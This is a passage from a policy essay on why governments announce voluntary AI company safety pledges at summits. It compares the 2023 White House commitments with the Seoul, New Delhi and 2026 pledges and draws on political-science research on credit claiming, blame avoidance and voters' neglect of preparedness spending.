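# Company AI safety pledges as summit deliverables and sources of political credit

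## The pledges and what makes them summit deliverables

Since 2023, governments that convene high-profile meetings on artificial intelligence (AI) have announced safety pledges by AI companies among the results. Companies make these pledges publicly to a government, and no law requires them to make or keep them. Official texts call the pledges "voluntary commitments". The White House obtained a set in July 2023. Britain, South Korea and India later did the same, and the White House obtained another set in September 2026 under a different president.

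Many of the governments that collect these pledges also say that AI may need binding rules, sometimes in the very document that announces the pledge. The Biden White House's 2023 fact sheet, archived in full by AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), said the administration would "pursue bipartisan legislation". The accord that President Trump and six companies signed in September 2026 says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Six weeks later, nine governments and nine companies agreed on the need for a predictable regulatory framework in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government. None of these texts sets a penalty for breaking a promise, which raises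 the question of why officials who believe binding rules may be necessary keep collecting promises that nobody can enforce.

Under Trump, the puzzle is instead why a president who wants no new rules bothered with a signed safety accord. On the day of the 2026 accord, he also promised that the US government would not limit the development of AI. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation.

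Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. In early December 2026, his AI task force and the companies set deadlines of 31 December for internal safety teams and outside evaluators, and 31 January 2027 for internal controls and compliance review committees. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, called these deadlines binding but could not name a consequence for missing them. The Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding, which seems the safer word for the deadlines too. The deadlines do make it easier to see whether a company has kept its voluntary promises.

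### From first meeting to photograph

A deliverable is a result that a host government can announce at a meeting. The host has good reason to want one ready by the opening day, because reporters will be there whether or not the talks have made progress.

Much of the work therefore comes earlier. In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. By the time seven companies came to the White House on 21 July, the administration had, by its own account, already consulted 20 other governments on the commitments. The visit served to announce an existing text. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others accepted the Dumfries House Principles in Britain around the start of December 2026. The principles took about two months to negotiate after King Charles III invited the parties to a meeting in Scotland. LaCasse quotes the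 King on the "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" during the process.

Officials do not always draft the pledges. A nonprofit, the Ditchley Foundation, drafted the Dumfries House text. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the company leaders had themselves drafted a list of principles at the White House in September 2026. A company that signs a pledge has an obvious interest in wording it can accept.

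Texts that governments and companies sign together also leave room for discretion, often in their verbs. In the Paris text of November 2026, developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting the models down. They only "acknowledge" the risk that people will strip the safeguards out of a model. They support independent evaluation "where appropriate", which leaves open who decides.

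Hosts then tend to release the text early in the event. At the first international AI summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the governments' declaration came out at the start, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *‘World-First’ Agreement on AI Reached* (2023). At Seoul, six months later, the company pledge appeared on the opening day. The UK government's press notice, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, carries statements from 25 people: three ministers, 13 people speaking for signatories, and nine others, most of them researchers or heads of policy organisations. All of them welcome the pledge, though a few ask for more. Collecting that many statements from several continents takes more than a morning, so the parties had presumably settled the substance before the summit began.

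India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the company pledge during the summit's opening ceremony. Even so, IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) called it a "landmark outcome" of the summit. Agreements among governments are harder to schedule than company pledges. Observers expected the New Delhi declaration on a Friday, but it came late on the Saturday, according to Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

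A photograph with the host leader is the last step in making company pledges a summit deliverable. Free Press Journal's *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026) reported that, after Vaishnaw's announcement, Prime Minister Narendra Modi posed with the heads of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and with Meta's chief AI officer. Such photo opportunities are less predictable than written pledges. When Modi prompted a line of executives to raise their hands together on stage, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not hold hands, which Axios (2026) described as a viral moment of the summit.

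Politicians can even announce an accord before releasing its text. Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson presented the September 2026 accord to reporters in the afternoon, before the full details were public. When Scribner and colleagues asked the White House for comment, it advised them to turn on notifications for the president's social media platform, where Trump posted the accord late that day.

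### Declarations, pledges and investment figures

A summit usually produces several deliverables, and it matters who makes each promise. Governments issue declarations. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the one at Bletchley Park, and 88 countries and international organisations adopted the nonbinding New Delhi declaration. These declarations consist mostly of principles and shared aims, so they contain little that a company could break.

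In a pledge, companies promise to do something, such as test a model or publish a document. Pledges can be separate from the agreements governments make with each other. The Australian government's page *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists three outcome documents from Seoul, all agreed between governments: a declaration, an annex and a ministerial statement. The list does not include the promise by 16 companies, which the hosts presented as a world first.

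Nolan judged the week of the New Delhi summit "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Vaishnaw said there that he expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology in India within two years. The Indian conglomerate Reliance and its telecom arm pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani Group committed $100 billion by 2035. These sums cover different periods, so a reader cannot simply add them up or compare them with the minister's total. Some of the money was also not new, since Microsoft's figure of $50 billion for the Global South by 2030 built on $17.5 billion it had committed to India the year before.

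Some texts include both governments and companies. The Bletchley Park agreement on testing was a chair's statement, which is the host's own account of what participants accepted. The statement, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), lists ten countries, the European Union and ten industry participants. In the host's broader summary (UK government, 2023), countries and companies agree to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. The UK government's closing press notice, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, called this a plan. The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 joins governments and companies more closely, since heads of government and chief executives signed a single text. Its lists of companies and governments do not include Google, Meta, xAI or the United States.

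### What the companies promised

Most of the pledges concern frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) defines as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. Because the most advanced models change over time, a model at the frontier in 2023 can fall outside a pledge's scope by 2026 even if the pledge's wording stays the same.

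A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and responding to any it finds. Under the Seoul pledge, each framework must set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company plans to stay below them. The company promises not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below these thresholds. It sets the thresholds itself, with input from "trusted actors" that include its home government "as appropriate".

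Pre-deployment testing means outsiders, often a government institute, examine a model before its release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give a US government centre that assesses AI security risks early access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). An executive order that Trump signed in June allowed the government up to a month to vet the most advanced systems before release. Newsday reported that developers may decline to take part, so such testing remained voluntary in the United States almost three years after the first White House pledges.

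The table compares six occasions.

| Date | Occasion | Host | Company signatories | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House | United States | 7 | Internal and external testing before release |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | No signatures; chair's statement names 10 | Government testing before release |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | South Korea and United Kingdom | 16 at launch | Publish a safety framework |
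| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | France | No joint pledge | None; Seoul frameworks fell due |
| 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi | India | At least 11 | Publish data on AI use; test in more languages |
| 29 September 2026 | White House | United States | 6 | Internal controls and outside audits |

The company counts are not strictly comparable. The Bletchley Park count includes Google and Google DeepMind as separate participants, although one owns the other. The British government added organisations to the Seoul list on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, according to the update note on its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The New Delhi figure comes from a consultancy, The Asia Group, which names 11 organisations as examples, so the full list may be longer.

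The French summit in February 2025 produced no joint company pledge on frontier safety. It mattered to the Seoul signatories mainly as a deadline, because they had promised to publish their frameworks by then. The New Delhi pledge does not cover severe risks, and Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, complained to Nolan that the official outcome left out dangers that people were urgently discussing in the corridors.

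Some announcements also repeat earlier promises. The 2023 White House pledge has eight parts, from security testing to using AI to address society's greatest challenges. The Seoul text restates all eight in slightly different words before covering safety frameworks. NPR noted in 2026 that the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures in some form, or had promised them before. One question is therefore why a host would want to announce the same promise again.

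### Two explanations

One reason pledges become summit deliverables is political credit. Political scientists use the term credit-claiming for acting so that voters believe a particular politician caused something good. For example, after the September 2026 accord, David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasted this with Amodei, who signed the same page and called it only "a start". Others may also give politicians credit. After the Bletchley Park summit, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak "deserves enormous credit" (Axios, *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*, 2023).

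A related idea is symbolic policy, a government act that mainly changes how people feel about a problem and does little about the problem itself. NPR described the White House meeting of September 2026 as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. That alone does not make the accord symbolic, because a measure can calm people and also work, and politicians can claim credit for policies that do a great deal of good. The political credit explanation is only that officials gain more from a promise they can announce on a chosen day, beside the people who made it, than from a law that takes years and has many authors, which does not imply that they act in bad faith.

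The rival "bridge" explanation is that officials use pledges as a stopgap while they prepare binding rules. Several people close to the pledges have described them this way. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, said at the time of the Seoul summit that the commitments helped lay a foundation for domestic regulation. In the same press notice, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, wrote that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Stuart Russell, another prominent computer scientist, hoped that the New Delhi pledge would begin a process leading to binding international agreements. Duball also called the 2026 accord a stopgap, but with Congress at an impasse and the president opposed to legislation, it is unclear what binding rules, if any, would follow it.

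Both accounts can be true of the same official, who may want political credit as well as binding rules, but they lead to different predictions. If pledges are a step toward binding rules, we would expect officials to work on those rules while the pledges are in effect, and parts of the pledges to become legal duties later. If credit is the main motive, we would expect attention to peak on the day of the announcement, and hosts to care more about how many companies sign than about whether they keep their promises.

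## Why politicians get credit for announcements

Most of what political scientists know about credit claiming comes from studies of the US Congress. In *Congress* (1974), David Mayhew described three kinds of activity that members routinely engage in to get re-elected: advertising, position taking and credit claiming.

Advertising means spreading one's name in a favourable light, with little or no political content. One congressman was famous for turning up uninvited at wedding anniversaries. Only about half the electorate could name their House member, so name recognition was valuable in itself. Position taking means publicly stating a judgement, for instance that a war should end. The politician only has to say something pleasing, not make anything happen.

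Credit claiming is harder because other people have to believe the claim. For Mayhew, these people included interest groups, newspapers and the president as well as voters. Such groups, and the president, can follow Congress closely and help or hurt a member at election time.

### Why large achievements earn little credit

Mayhew observed that voters cannot simply credit or blame one member of Congress for everything the government does, because there are 535 members. Each therefore has to find some piece of government activity for which he or she can believably take responsibility. This is usually what Mayhew called a particularized benefit, such as a dam, a grant or help finding a lost pension cheque. Such a benefit goes to a specific person, group or district, and is small enough for one politician to be recognised as its sponsor. The government also hands it out case by case, so the politician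 seems to have had a say in the decision. Social security cheques do not qualify, because voters don't think a member of Congress decides who gets them.

Whether the politician did anything matters less. Mayhew wrote that a member of Congress may get credit for a dam he had nothing to do with building, because voters expect members to bring dams home. He quoted a Republican on the House Public Works Committee who said of such projects that "if your name is associated with it, you get all the credit".

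Mayhew concluded, however, that members of Congress gain little by claiming credit for large achievements before broad electorates, though they may do better with small, well-informed audiences. If a congressman told an audience that he was responsible for a bill to curb inflation, Mayhew thought, hardly anyone would believe him. Many other members probably supported the same bill, so a sensible voter would divide the credit among them. Voters also know little about how Congress works and cannot easily check the claim.

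Politicians find it hard to claim credit for results on large issues, and AI safety adds further difficulties. If testing stops a model from helping someone build a weapon, everyone benefits slightly and no district benefits in particular. Voters also can't see the benefit, because it is the absence of an event. Companies, government institutes and other countries' regulators would all share responsibility for it. Few voters could judge whether a given safety test was any good.

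A signing event is easier for voters to follow than a change in AI safety, because it shows a particular politician getting well-known companies to promise something on a particular day. Basu described the technology leaders at the White House in September 2026 as crowded around a single table. Viewers could not tell from that scene whether AI had become safer, but they could see who had called the meeting. The politician can claim credit for the promise as soon as the companies sign it, without waiting for evidence of safety that may never come.

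The host's contribution can be as hard to establish as the congressman's part in the dam. Trump presented the September accord, but according to Zuckerberg, the company leaders drafted the list of principles themselves. Still, somebody had to bring competitors together, and a president is one of the few people who can do that.

A summit host can also claim a pledge as an achievement on the day companies make it, while an official who backs an AI bill can claim an achievement only if it passes. Until then, the official has only stated an opinion. In a note, Mayhew classed introducing bills as position taking rather than credit claiming, and added that voters probably give claims of credit for introducing them about the value they deserve.

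Mayhew was writing about legislators, but presidents, prime ministers and their ministers host AI summits. A head of government is much closer to his imaginary case of a single congressman. Voters may well believe a president who claims credit for something large, whether a pledge or a law. Mayhew's argument therefore better explains why an ordinary member of Congress might neglect AI safety than why a president would prefer a pledge to a statute. The stronger reasons for a president to prefer a pledge are that laws are slow to pass and have many authors.

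### Whether voters respond to the claims

Using observational data and experiments, Grimmer, Messing and Westwood (2012) found in *How Words and Money Cultivate a Personal Vote* that legislators gained more support from messages claiming credit for spending in their districts than from other nonpartisan messages. Voters also responded more to the number of messages than to the amount of money claimed. Political scientists had long assumed that the spending itself increases support for a district's representative, but Grimmer, Messing and Westwood doubted that voters have the information or the motivation to give credit this way.

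Given this finding, a legislator would probably get more credit for announcing five small grants than one large one. One plausible reason is that most people don't know whether $5 million is a lot for a hospital wing, but they notice a name that keeps coming up. The same may be true of AI pledges, since few voters could say whether a promise of outside audits is stronger than a promise of outside testing. If so, a summit host would gain little credit from negotiating tougher wording and more from holding another event.

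That would help explain why governments announce promises that companies have already made. The explanation fits best when the same politician makes the announcements, as Trump did several times in 2026. But when the Seoul text restated the 2023 White House pledge, the hosts were different politicians with different voters, and none of them had yet received credit for it at home.

Experiments like these are hard to apply to real politics because the participants have to read the message. In *Credit Claiming and Accountability for Legislative Effectiveness*, Simas, Kistner and colleagues (2025) compared what happens in experiments with what happens outside them. In their experiments, they showed participants randomly chosen messages from a hypothetical legislator. Those who saw a credit claim were more satisfied with the legislator and thought him or her more effective, and more of them believed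 the claims than disbelieved them.

Simas and colleagues then collected the real credit claims that members of Congress made on social media and in email newsletters between 2009 and 2022. They matched these with surveys of constituents, which gave them 3,814 observations, each covering one member in one session. Members who claimed more credit had no higher approval, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even a small advantage. The researchers think this is because hardly anyone sees the claims. They estimate that between 1% and 5% of constituents subscribe to a member's newsletter or follow the member on social media. The earlier study by Grimmer and colleagues found a link between senators' press releases and their approval in a 2006 survey, but Simas and colleagues describe it as only marginally significant.

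Many voters may never hear of a pledge or may forget it within a week, which is a problem for the view that officials collect pledges to win votes. A president's meeting with famous executives reaches far more people than a congressman's newsletter, so the problem may be smaller for hosts of AI summits, but this is not certain.

Officials could still want the credit for other reasons. Simas and colleagues suggest that legislators may aim their claims at interest groups, the media and fellow politicians, which fits Mayhew's remark about small, well-informed audiences. An AI summit brings together such an audience. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, who said that Sunak deserved enormous credit for Bletchley Park, represented an industry whose goodwill a prime minister might value whether or not voters noticed.

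### Disasters that do not happen

The closest research to AI safety is on floods, hurricanes and earthquakes, where governments can prevent damage or pay for it afterwards. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied how American voters reward each kind of spending. They used results from almost every US county in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they added up federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness in the three years before each election. Preparedness included flood defences, training for firefighters and planning for earthquakes.

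In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

vote share of the president's party = county effect + year effect + *a* × damage + *b* × relief + *c* × preparedness + *d* × previous vote share

The county effect removes lasting differences between counties, such as always voting Republican or always flooding. The year effect removes influences on the whole country in a given election, such as the economy. With both removed, the estimate shows whether the president's party did better in a county that had received more money than usual. Healy and Malhotra measured spending as the logarithm of dollars per person plus one, to keep a few very large sums from dominating the result.

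Voters rewarded relief spending. When the equation also accounts for earlier preparedness spending, *b* is 0.454. If the government raises relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person, the gain is 0.454 × ln(11/2), or about 0.77 percentage points of the vote. Healy and Malhotra calculated that one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. For preparedness, *c* is −0.136 with a standard error of 0.104, so they could not distinguish the effect from zero.

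Yet a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the following cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the increase saved roughly $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness is worth about $15 when later years are included, after allowing for interest and the wear on flood defences. This is an average over past projects, and they note that the next project would probably save somewhat less.

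Governments largely acted in line with these rewards. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party also received more relief, but preparedness spending did not follow this pattern.

Whether this finding explains why officials hold ceremonies instead of doing AI safety work, which is also prevention, depends on why voters ignored preparedness. Healy and Malhotra tested several reasons. One was that voters overlooked projects that outlasted a president's term, but voters did not reward projects that began and ended within one term either. The researchers also tested whether voters noticed only the biggest projects, and found no size above which voters began to respond.

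Voters' response did depend on who received the money. They rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, but gave no measurable reward for collective relief, such as grants to clear debris.

An AI safety pledge gives nobody money, so on this evidence it should earn a politician about as little credit as a flood wall does, however easy it is to obtain. The credit explanation therefore holds only if publicity can do for a pledge what direct payment did for relief. That assumption is reasonable, since a signing at the White House attracts press coverage that flood planning does not, but Healy and Malhotra could not test it because they had no measure of media coverage.

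The study more firmly supports the narrower claim that officials have weak electoral reasons to fund slow AI safety work, such as employing staff to test models year after year, even if that work is very good value. A pledge costs the host almost nothing by comparison, so even a small or uncertain reward could make it worthwhile.

### Avoiding blame

Officials may also collect pledges because they fear voters will blame them if something goes wrong. *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore try to keep politically dangerous issues off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass decisions to someone else or join whichever side is popular. Weaver wrote that they will even give up power over decisions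 that would offer them good chances to claim credit.

That last point matters to the choice between a pledge and a law. Suppose a law gave a regulator the power to approve or block new AI models. If an approved model then did serious harm, voters could blame the government for letting it through. Under a voluntary pledge, the company decides, and if harm follows, officials can point out that the company broke its word. Basu summed up the terms of the September 2026 meeting partly as an instruction to the companies to police themselves, which suits politicians who don't want that responsibility.

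Blame avoidance does not fully explain why politicians host televised meetings about the dangers of AI. Voters will remember the host if the promises fail, so a politician who wanted only to avoid blame would be safer keeping the subject off the agenda. Blame avoidance makes more sense once the public is already worried and silence is risky too. A pledge then lets officials show that they acted, while the companies remain responsible for the results.

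Officials can hold a signing event out of either a desire for credit or a fear of blame, but the two motives should lead them to act differently later. An official who wants credit will keep mentioning the pledge, while one who fears blame will mention it mainly after an accident and will stress what the companies promised.

### What each explanation leads us to expect

None of these studies measures whether voters reward anyone for an AI pledge or a summit result, and it is unclear whether anybody has tested this. Researchers could do so fairly simply by showing some voters a news report about a pledge, others a report about an AI bill and others no report, then asking them all what they think of the official involved. Without such a test, the case for political credit rests on American research, mostly about local spending. Voters in Britain, South Korea and India may behave differently,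 and American voters may respond differently to AI than to local spending.

We can't observe a politician's motive directly, but we can observe how hosts announce pledges and what they do next. The table lists what we would expect to see if officials mainly want credit, and what we would expect if the bridge explanation holds.

| What to look at | If officials mainly want credit | If the pledge is a bridge to law |
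|---|---|---|
| The announcement | Names the official who "secured" the promise | Also names the office that will take the work forward |
| The signatories | Many companies, and famous ones | The companies whose models carry the risk, famous or not |
| The months afterwards | Nobody in government checks | Dated steps, and public reports on progress |
| The next pledge | A new subject that suits the host's priorities | The same subject, with firmer terms |
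| Legislation | A mention at most | A bill or regulation that builds on the pledge |

Some of these signs are much more informative than others. The wording of an announcement proves little, because almost every government press office praises its leader. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) is typical. It opens with Trump bringing the leading AI companies together and credits his leadership just before listing seven of them, including Amazon and xAI.

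Politicians who boast can also work hard. Simas and colleagues found that the members of Congress who claimed the most credit were the most effective at making law. A summit host who takes credit for a pledge may later push for a statute.

The list of signatories is nearly as hard to interpret, because the major developers are famous and an official who cared only about safety would also want all of them to sign. But if a host works hard to sign a household name that does not build frontier models and ignores a little-known company with a capable model, the desire for credit is the better explanation.

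The pledges have covered several subjects. In the Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026, which dealt with electricity prices, companies agreed to build, bring or buy new power generation for their data centres and to cover the cost of delivering the power. By September the subject was the safety of frontier AI. The White House also announced that companies and other organisations would provide resources for teaching young people about AI. ExecutiveGov reported this under the headline *White House Secures Commitments From Major Orgs to Advance AI Education*, which credits the White House with securing the commitments.

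The White House has used the same kind of promise for household bills, schools and severe risks. This fits the idea that hosts choose subjects that suit them at the time, but these are separate problems, and a government may sensibly want a promise about each. The change of subject supports the credit explanation only if officials stop following up the old pledge once they have a new one.

Monitoring is the best test of whether officials want more than credit, because a host government that checks whether companies keep their promises may find that they do not, and then has to explain why it praised the pledge. An official who wants only credit has good reason not to check, while one who is preparing a law needs to know which promises companies can keep, what they cost and where the wording is too loose.

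The September 2026 accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). These measures let companies and their auditors examine AI systems, but they do not in themselves tell the public whether a company has set up the controls it promised. The deadlines that Trump's AI task force later set with the companies come closer to what the bridge explanation requires, because they give outsiders a date on which to ask whether the companies have done what they agreed to do. If the government reports which companies met the deadlines, that will count against the view that the accord was only for show.

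Talk of future legislation should count for less than monitoring. The White House is considering making the September accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. An official can consider a law for years without consequence, and mentioning one may make a voluntary promise sound more serious than it is. A draft bill or proposed regulation would be better evidence, especially if it reused the accord's terms.

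A president can want a new law and fail to get it through Congress, so the lack of one does not prove bad faith. It is fairer to judge summit hosts by what they control. Without a vote in the legislature, they can publish a proposal, pay for staff to check the promises and ask companies for progress reports.

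## How the White House obtained its first AI pledges in 2023

The Biden White House obtained a public pledge from AI companies 78 days after first meeting with their leaders. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. Between those dates, President Biden signed an executive order that made a small part of the pledge compulsory, so the episode is a good early test of whether pledges lead to law.

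### Eleven weeks

White House staff were working on AI before they met the companies. CNN's Diamond reported in *From ChatGPT to executive orders* that in early April 2023 Biden watched an aide ask ChatGPT to turn a Supreme Court ruling into a Bruce Springsteen song. That spring, senior officials met two or three times a week to work on AI policy. The office of Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, led the effort.

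On 4 May, Vice President Harris and nine other officials met the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Biden stopped by briefly. According to MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility*, he told the executives he hoped they could "educate us" about what would best protect society. The White House (2023) listed three topics for the meeting: openness about AI systems, ways to check that they are safe, and protection against attackers. The executives promised only to continue the discussions. The July pledge covered much the same topics under the headings of trust, safety and security.

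By 9 June, five weeks later, Zients had told a podcast that companies were "stepping forward with commitments that we're working on right now". Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023) reported that the administration chose a voluntary approach partly because it feared regulation would be too slow. Later that month a senior official told Diamond to expect an announcement in July. The official said the companies were drafting the promises in coordination with the White House, and that the government would use "appropriate methods" to make sure the companies kept them.

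Zients and his colleague Bruce Reed did much of the persuading, according to Axios' *Zients hints at last-minute Biden action on AI* (2024). The White House also held a second meeting about cybersecurity threats at the companies' request. Biden met a group of AI researchers in San Francisco on 20 June, and Harris met civil rights, labour and consumer groups in July. By then the drafting was well under way, which lends some support to a complaint by Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University. She told NPR that people with a financial stake in AI had been at the forefront of the White House's announcements and should not be leading the conversation.

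Biden announced the pledge in a six-minute speech in the Roosevelt Room on 21 July. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he called the commitments "real" and "concrete", and said that most of the leaders he had met in May were there again. But the July guest list in Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* included only one of the four chief executives who came in May, Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI sent other senior executives. The other three of the seven companies were Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection AI.

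Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection, called the industry "supercompetitive" and said the rivals "wouldn't come together under other circumstances" (Claims Journal, 2023).

### What the companies promised

One of the eight commitments concerns red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. Another concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it.

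Several observers thought the companies were already doing much of what they promised. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) said the package formalised and expanded some existing measures. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, judged every promise except watermarking relatively easy to fulfil. The table lists each commitment and how much it added to existing practice.

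| Commitment | What the companies agreed to do | How much it added |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders look for dangers, from help with weapons to bias | Many companies already did this; the text set no common test |
| Information sharing | Set up or join a forum on safety standards and exchange warnings | Probably a good deal, since it needed rivals to cooperate |
| Protecting model weights | Limit access and watch for insider threats | Little in principle, since the weights were valuable property |
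| Reports of flaws | Offer outsiders prizes for finding weaknesses | Companies could use their existing prize schemes |
| Labelling AI content | Build watermarks or similar marks for sound and images | The most, though text was exempt |
| Public reports | Publish the abilities, limits and safety tests of major new models | Some companies already did this; the text did not say in how much detail |
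| Research on social risks | Study bias, privacy and the protection of children | Little; the text set no amount |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as cancer and climate change | Little; leading companies already did such work |

Even the easier promises could require real effort. In the Macau Daily Times article *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards*, Suleyman called the red-teaming promise "pretty significant" because companies would share their methods of breaking models with competitors.

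Some companies also moved quickly on information sharing. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum. Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought the forum made the information-sharing pledge more credible, but noted that Amazon, Meta and Inflection had not joined. The companies must have planned the forum before 21 July, so it is unclear whether the pledge caused it.

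The main weakness of the red-teaming promise is that, as Ee and O'Brien pointed out, the companies did not explain how the test results would affect whether they released a model. A company could find a serious danger, publish it and release the model anyway without breaking the promise.

The White House also left companies free to release their model weights publicly. In its July fact sheet, it said only that they should release weights "when intended" and after considering security risks. In the Center for a New American Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the think tank's Paul Scharre called this "a gaping hole." Meta had released the weights of its Llama 2 model that same week, and an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day. Meta could therefore sign the pledge without changing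 its policy on releasing weights, the issue that worried Scharre most.

The promise to label AI-generated content was the most demanding, but it had large exceptions. It covered sound and images that people might mistake for the real thing, and left out easily recognisable AI content such as the default voices of digital assistants. It also left out text, the main output of the most powerful systems. Caleb Withers, another CNAS researcher, called leaving out text a missed opportunity, though he accepted that people can defeat watermarks by paraphrasing.

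### Which models counted

The pledge's scope narrowed it more than any of these exceptions. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited commitments that mentioned particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 as examples of that frontier.

The promises about testing, model weights and public reports therefore did not cover any model that the public could use on the day of the announcement. They also did not cover any later model that was no better than GPT-4, as Tim Fist of CNAS pointed out. The limit did not apply to general promises, such as supporting research.

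The clause was defensible because new and more powerful models are the most likely to have dangers nobody has seen before, and a pledge covering every model would have been much harder to obtain. Fist thought so many developers could build narrower systems that getting promises from all of them would be nearly impossible.

But it was unclear what date "current" referred to. If it meant July 2023, the pledge would cover more and more models as the industry improved. If it meant the day of each release, the pledge would cover only a model that beat all its rivals, and a company in second place would have no obligations.

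In September the White House changed which models the pledges covered. Its *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applies the promises to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This included some models that the July wording would have exempted, such as one that was better than a trailing company's previous best but weaker than GPT-4. The new wording still excluded any model that was no more powerful than the company's existing best.

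The change made sense for the eight new signatories: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Few of them were likely to build a model more powerful than GPT-4, so under the July clause many could have signed without having any model to test. The White House did not say in the September text whether the first seven companies had also accepted the new test.

The September text was looser in other ways. Companies would now carry out red-teaming "in a manner consistent with" privacy laws, regulations and their contracts, and would look at particular dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A new introductory sentence added that different companies have different responsibilities. These qualifications are sensible for a group that included a chip maker and a software company, but they make it harder to show that any one company has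 broken its promise.

### How the White House described the pledges

In its fact sheets for the July and September announcements, the White House summarized the commitments and carefully divided the credit for them. In the July fact sheet, archived by AGORA, the administration "secures" the commitments in the headline and "has secured" them in the opening paragraph, while the companies "have chosen to undertake" them. The administration could take credit for obtaining the promises, and the companies for volunteering them. In the September fact sheet, the White House used "secured" three times before listing the promises.

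The White House stressed speed in both fact sheets. In July it wrote that the administration had "moved with urgency" and that the companies would act "immediately". This was a little misleading for the promises about particular models, because a company had nothing to test until it built a model more powerful than those already on sale.

In July, the White House described the pledges as "only a first step" towards binding obligations and said that managing the risks would require new laws and enforcement. The phrase "bridge to government action" appears twice in the September fact sheet but not in the July one. The July statements are evidence against the suspicion that officials invented the bridge explanation later to answer critics.

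Other changes between July and September softened the text. The White House dropped its promise to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities" and changed the phrase "insidiousness and prevalence", which described dangers such as bias, to "potential magnitude and prevalence".

When Apple signed on 26 July 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) called the pledges "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". The earlier metaphor had been a bridge to legislation, which implied that the pledges were temporary. One word from a press office proves little, but Congress had not passed that legislation, and the pledges were starting to look permanent.

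### The case for speed

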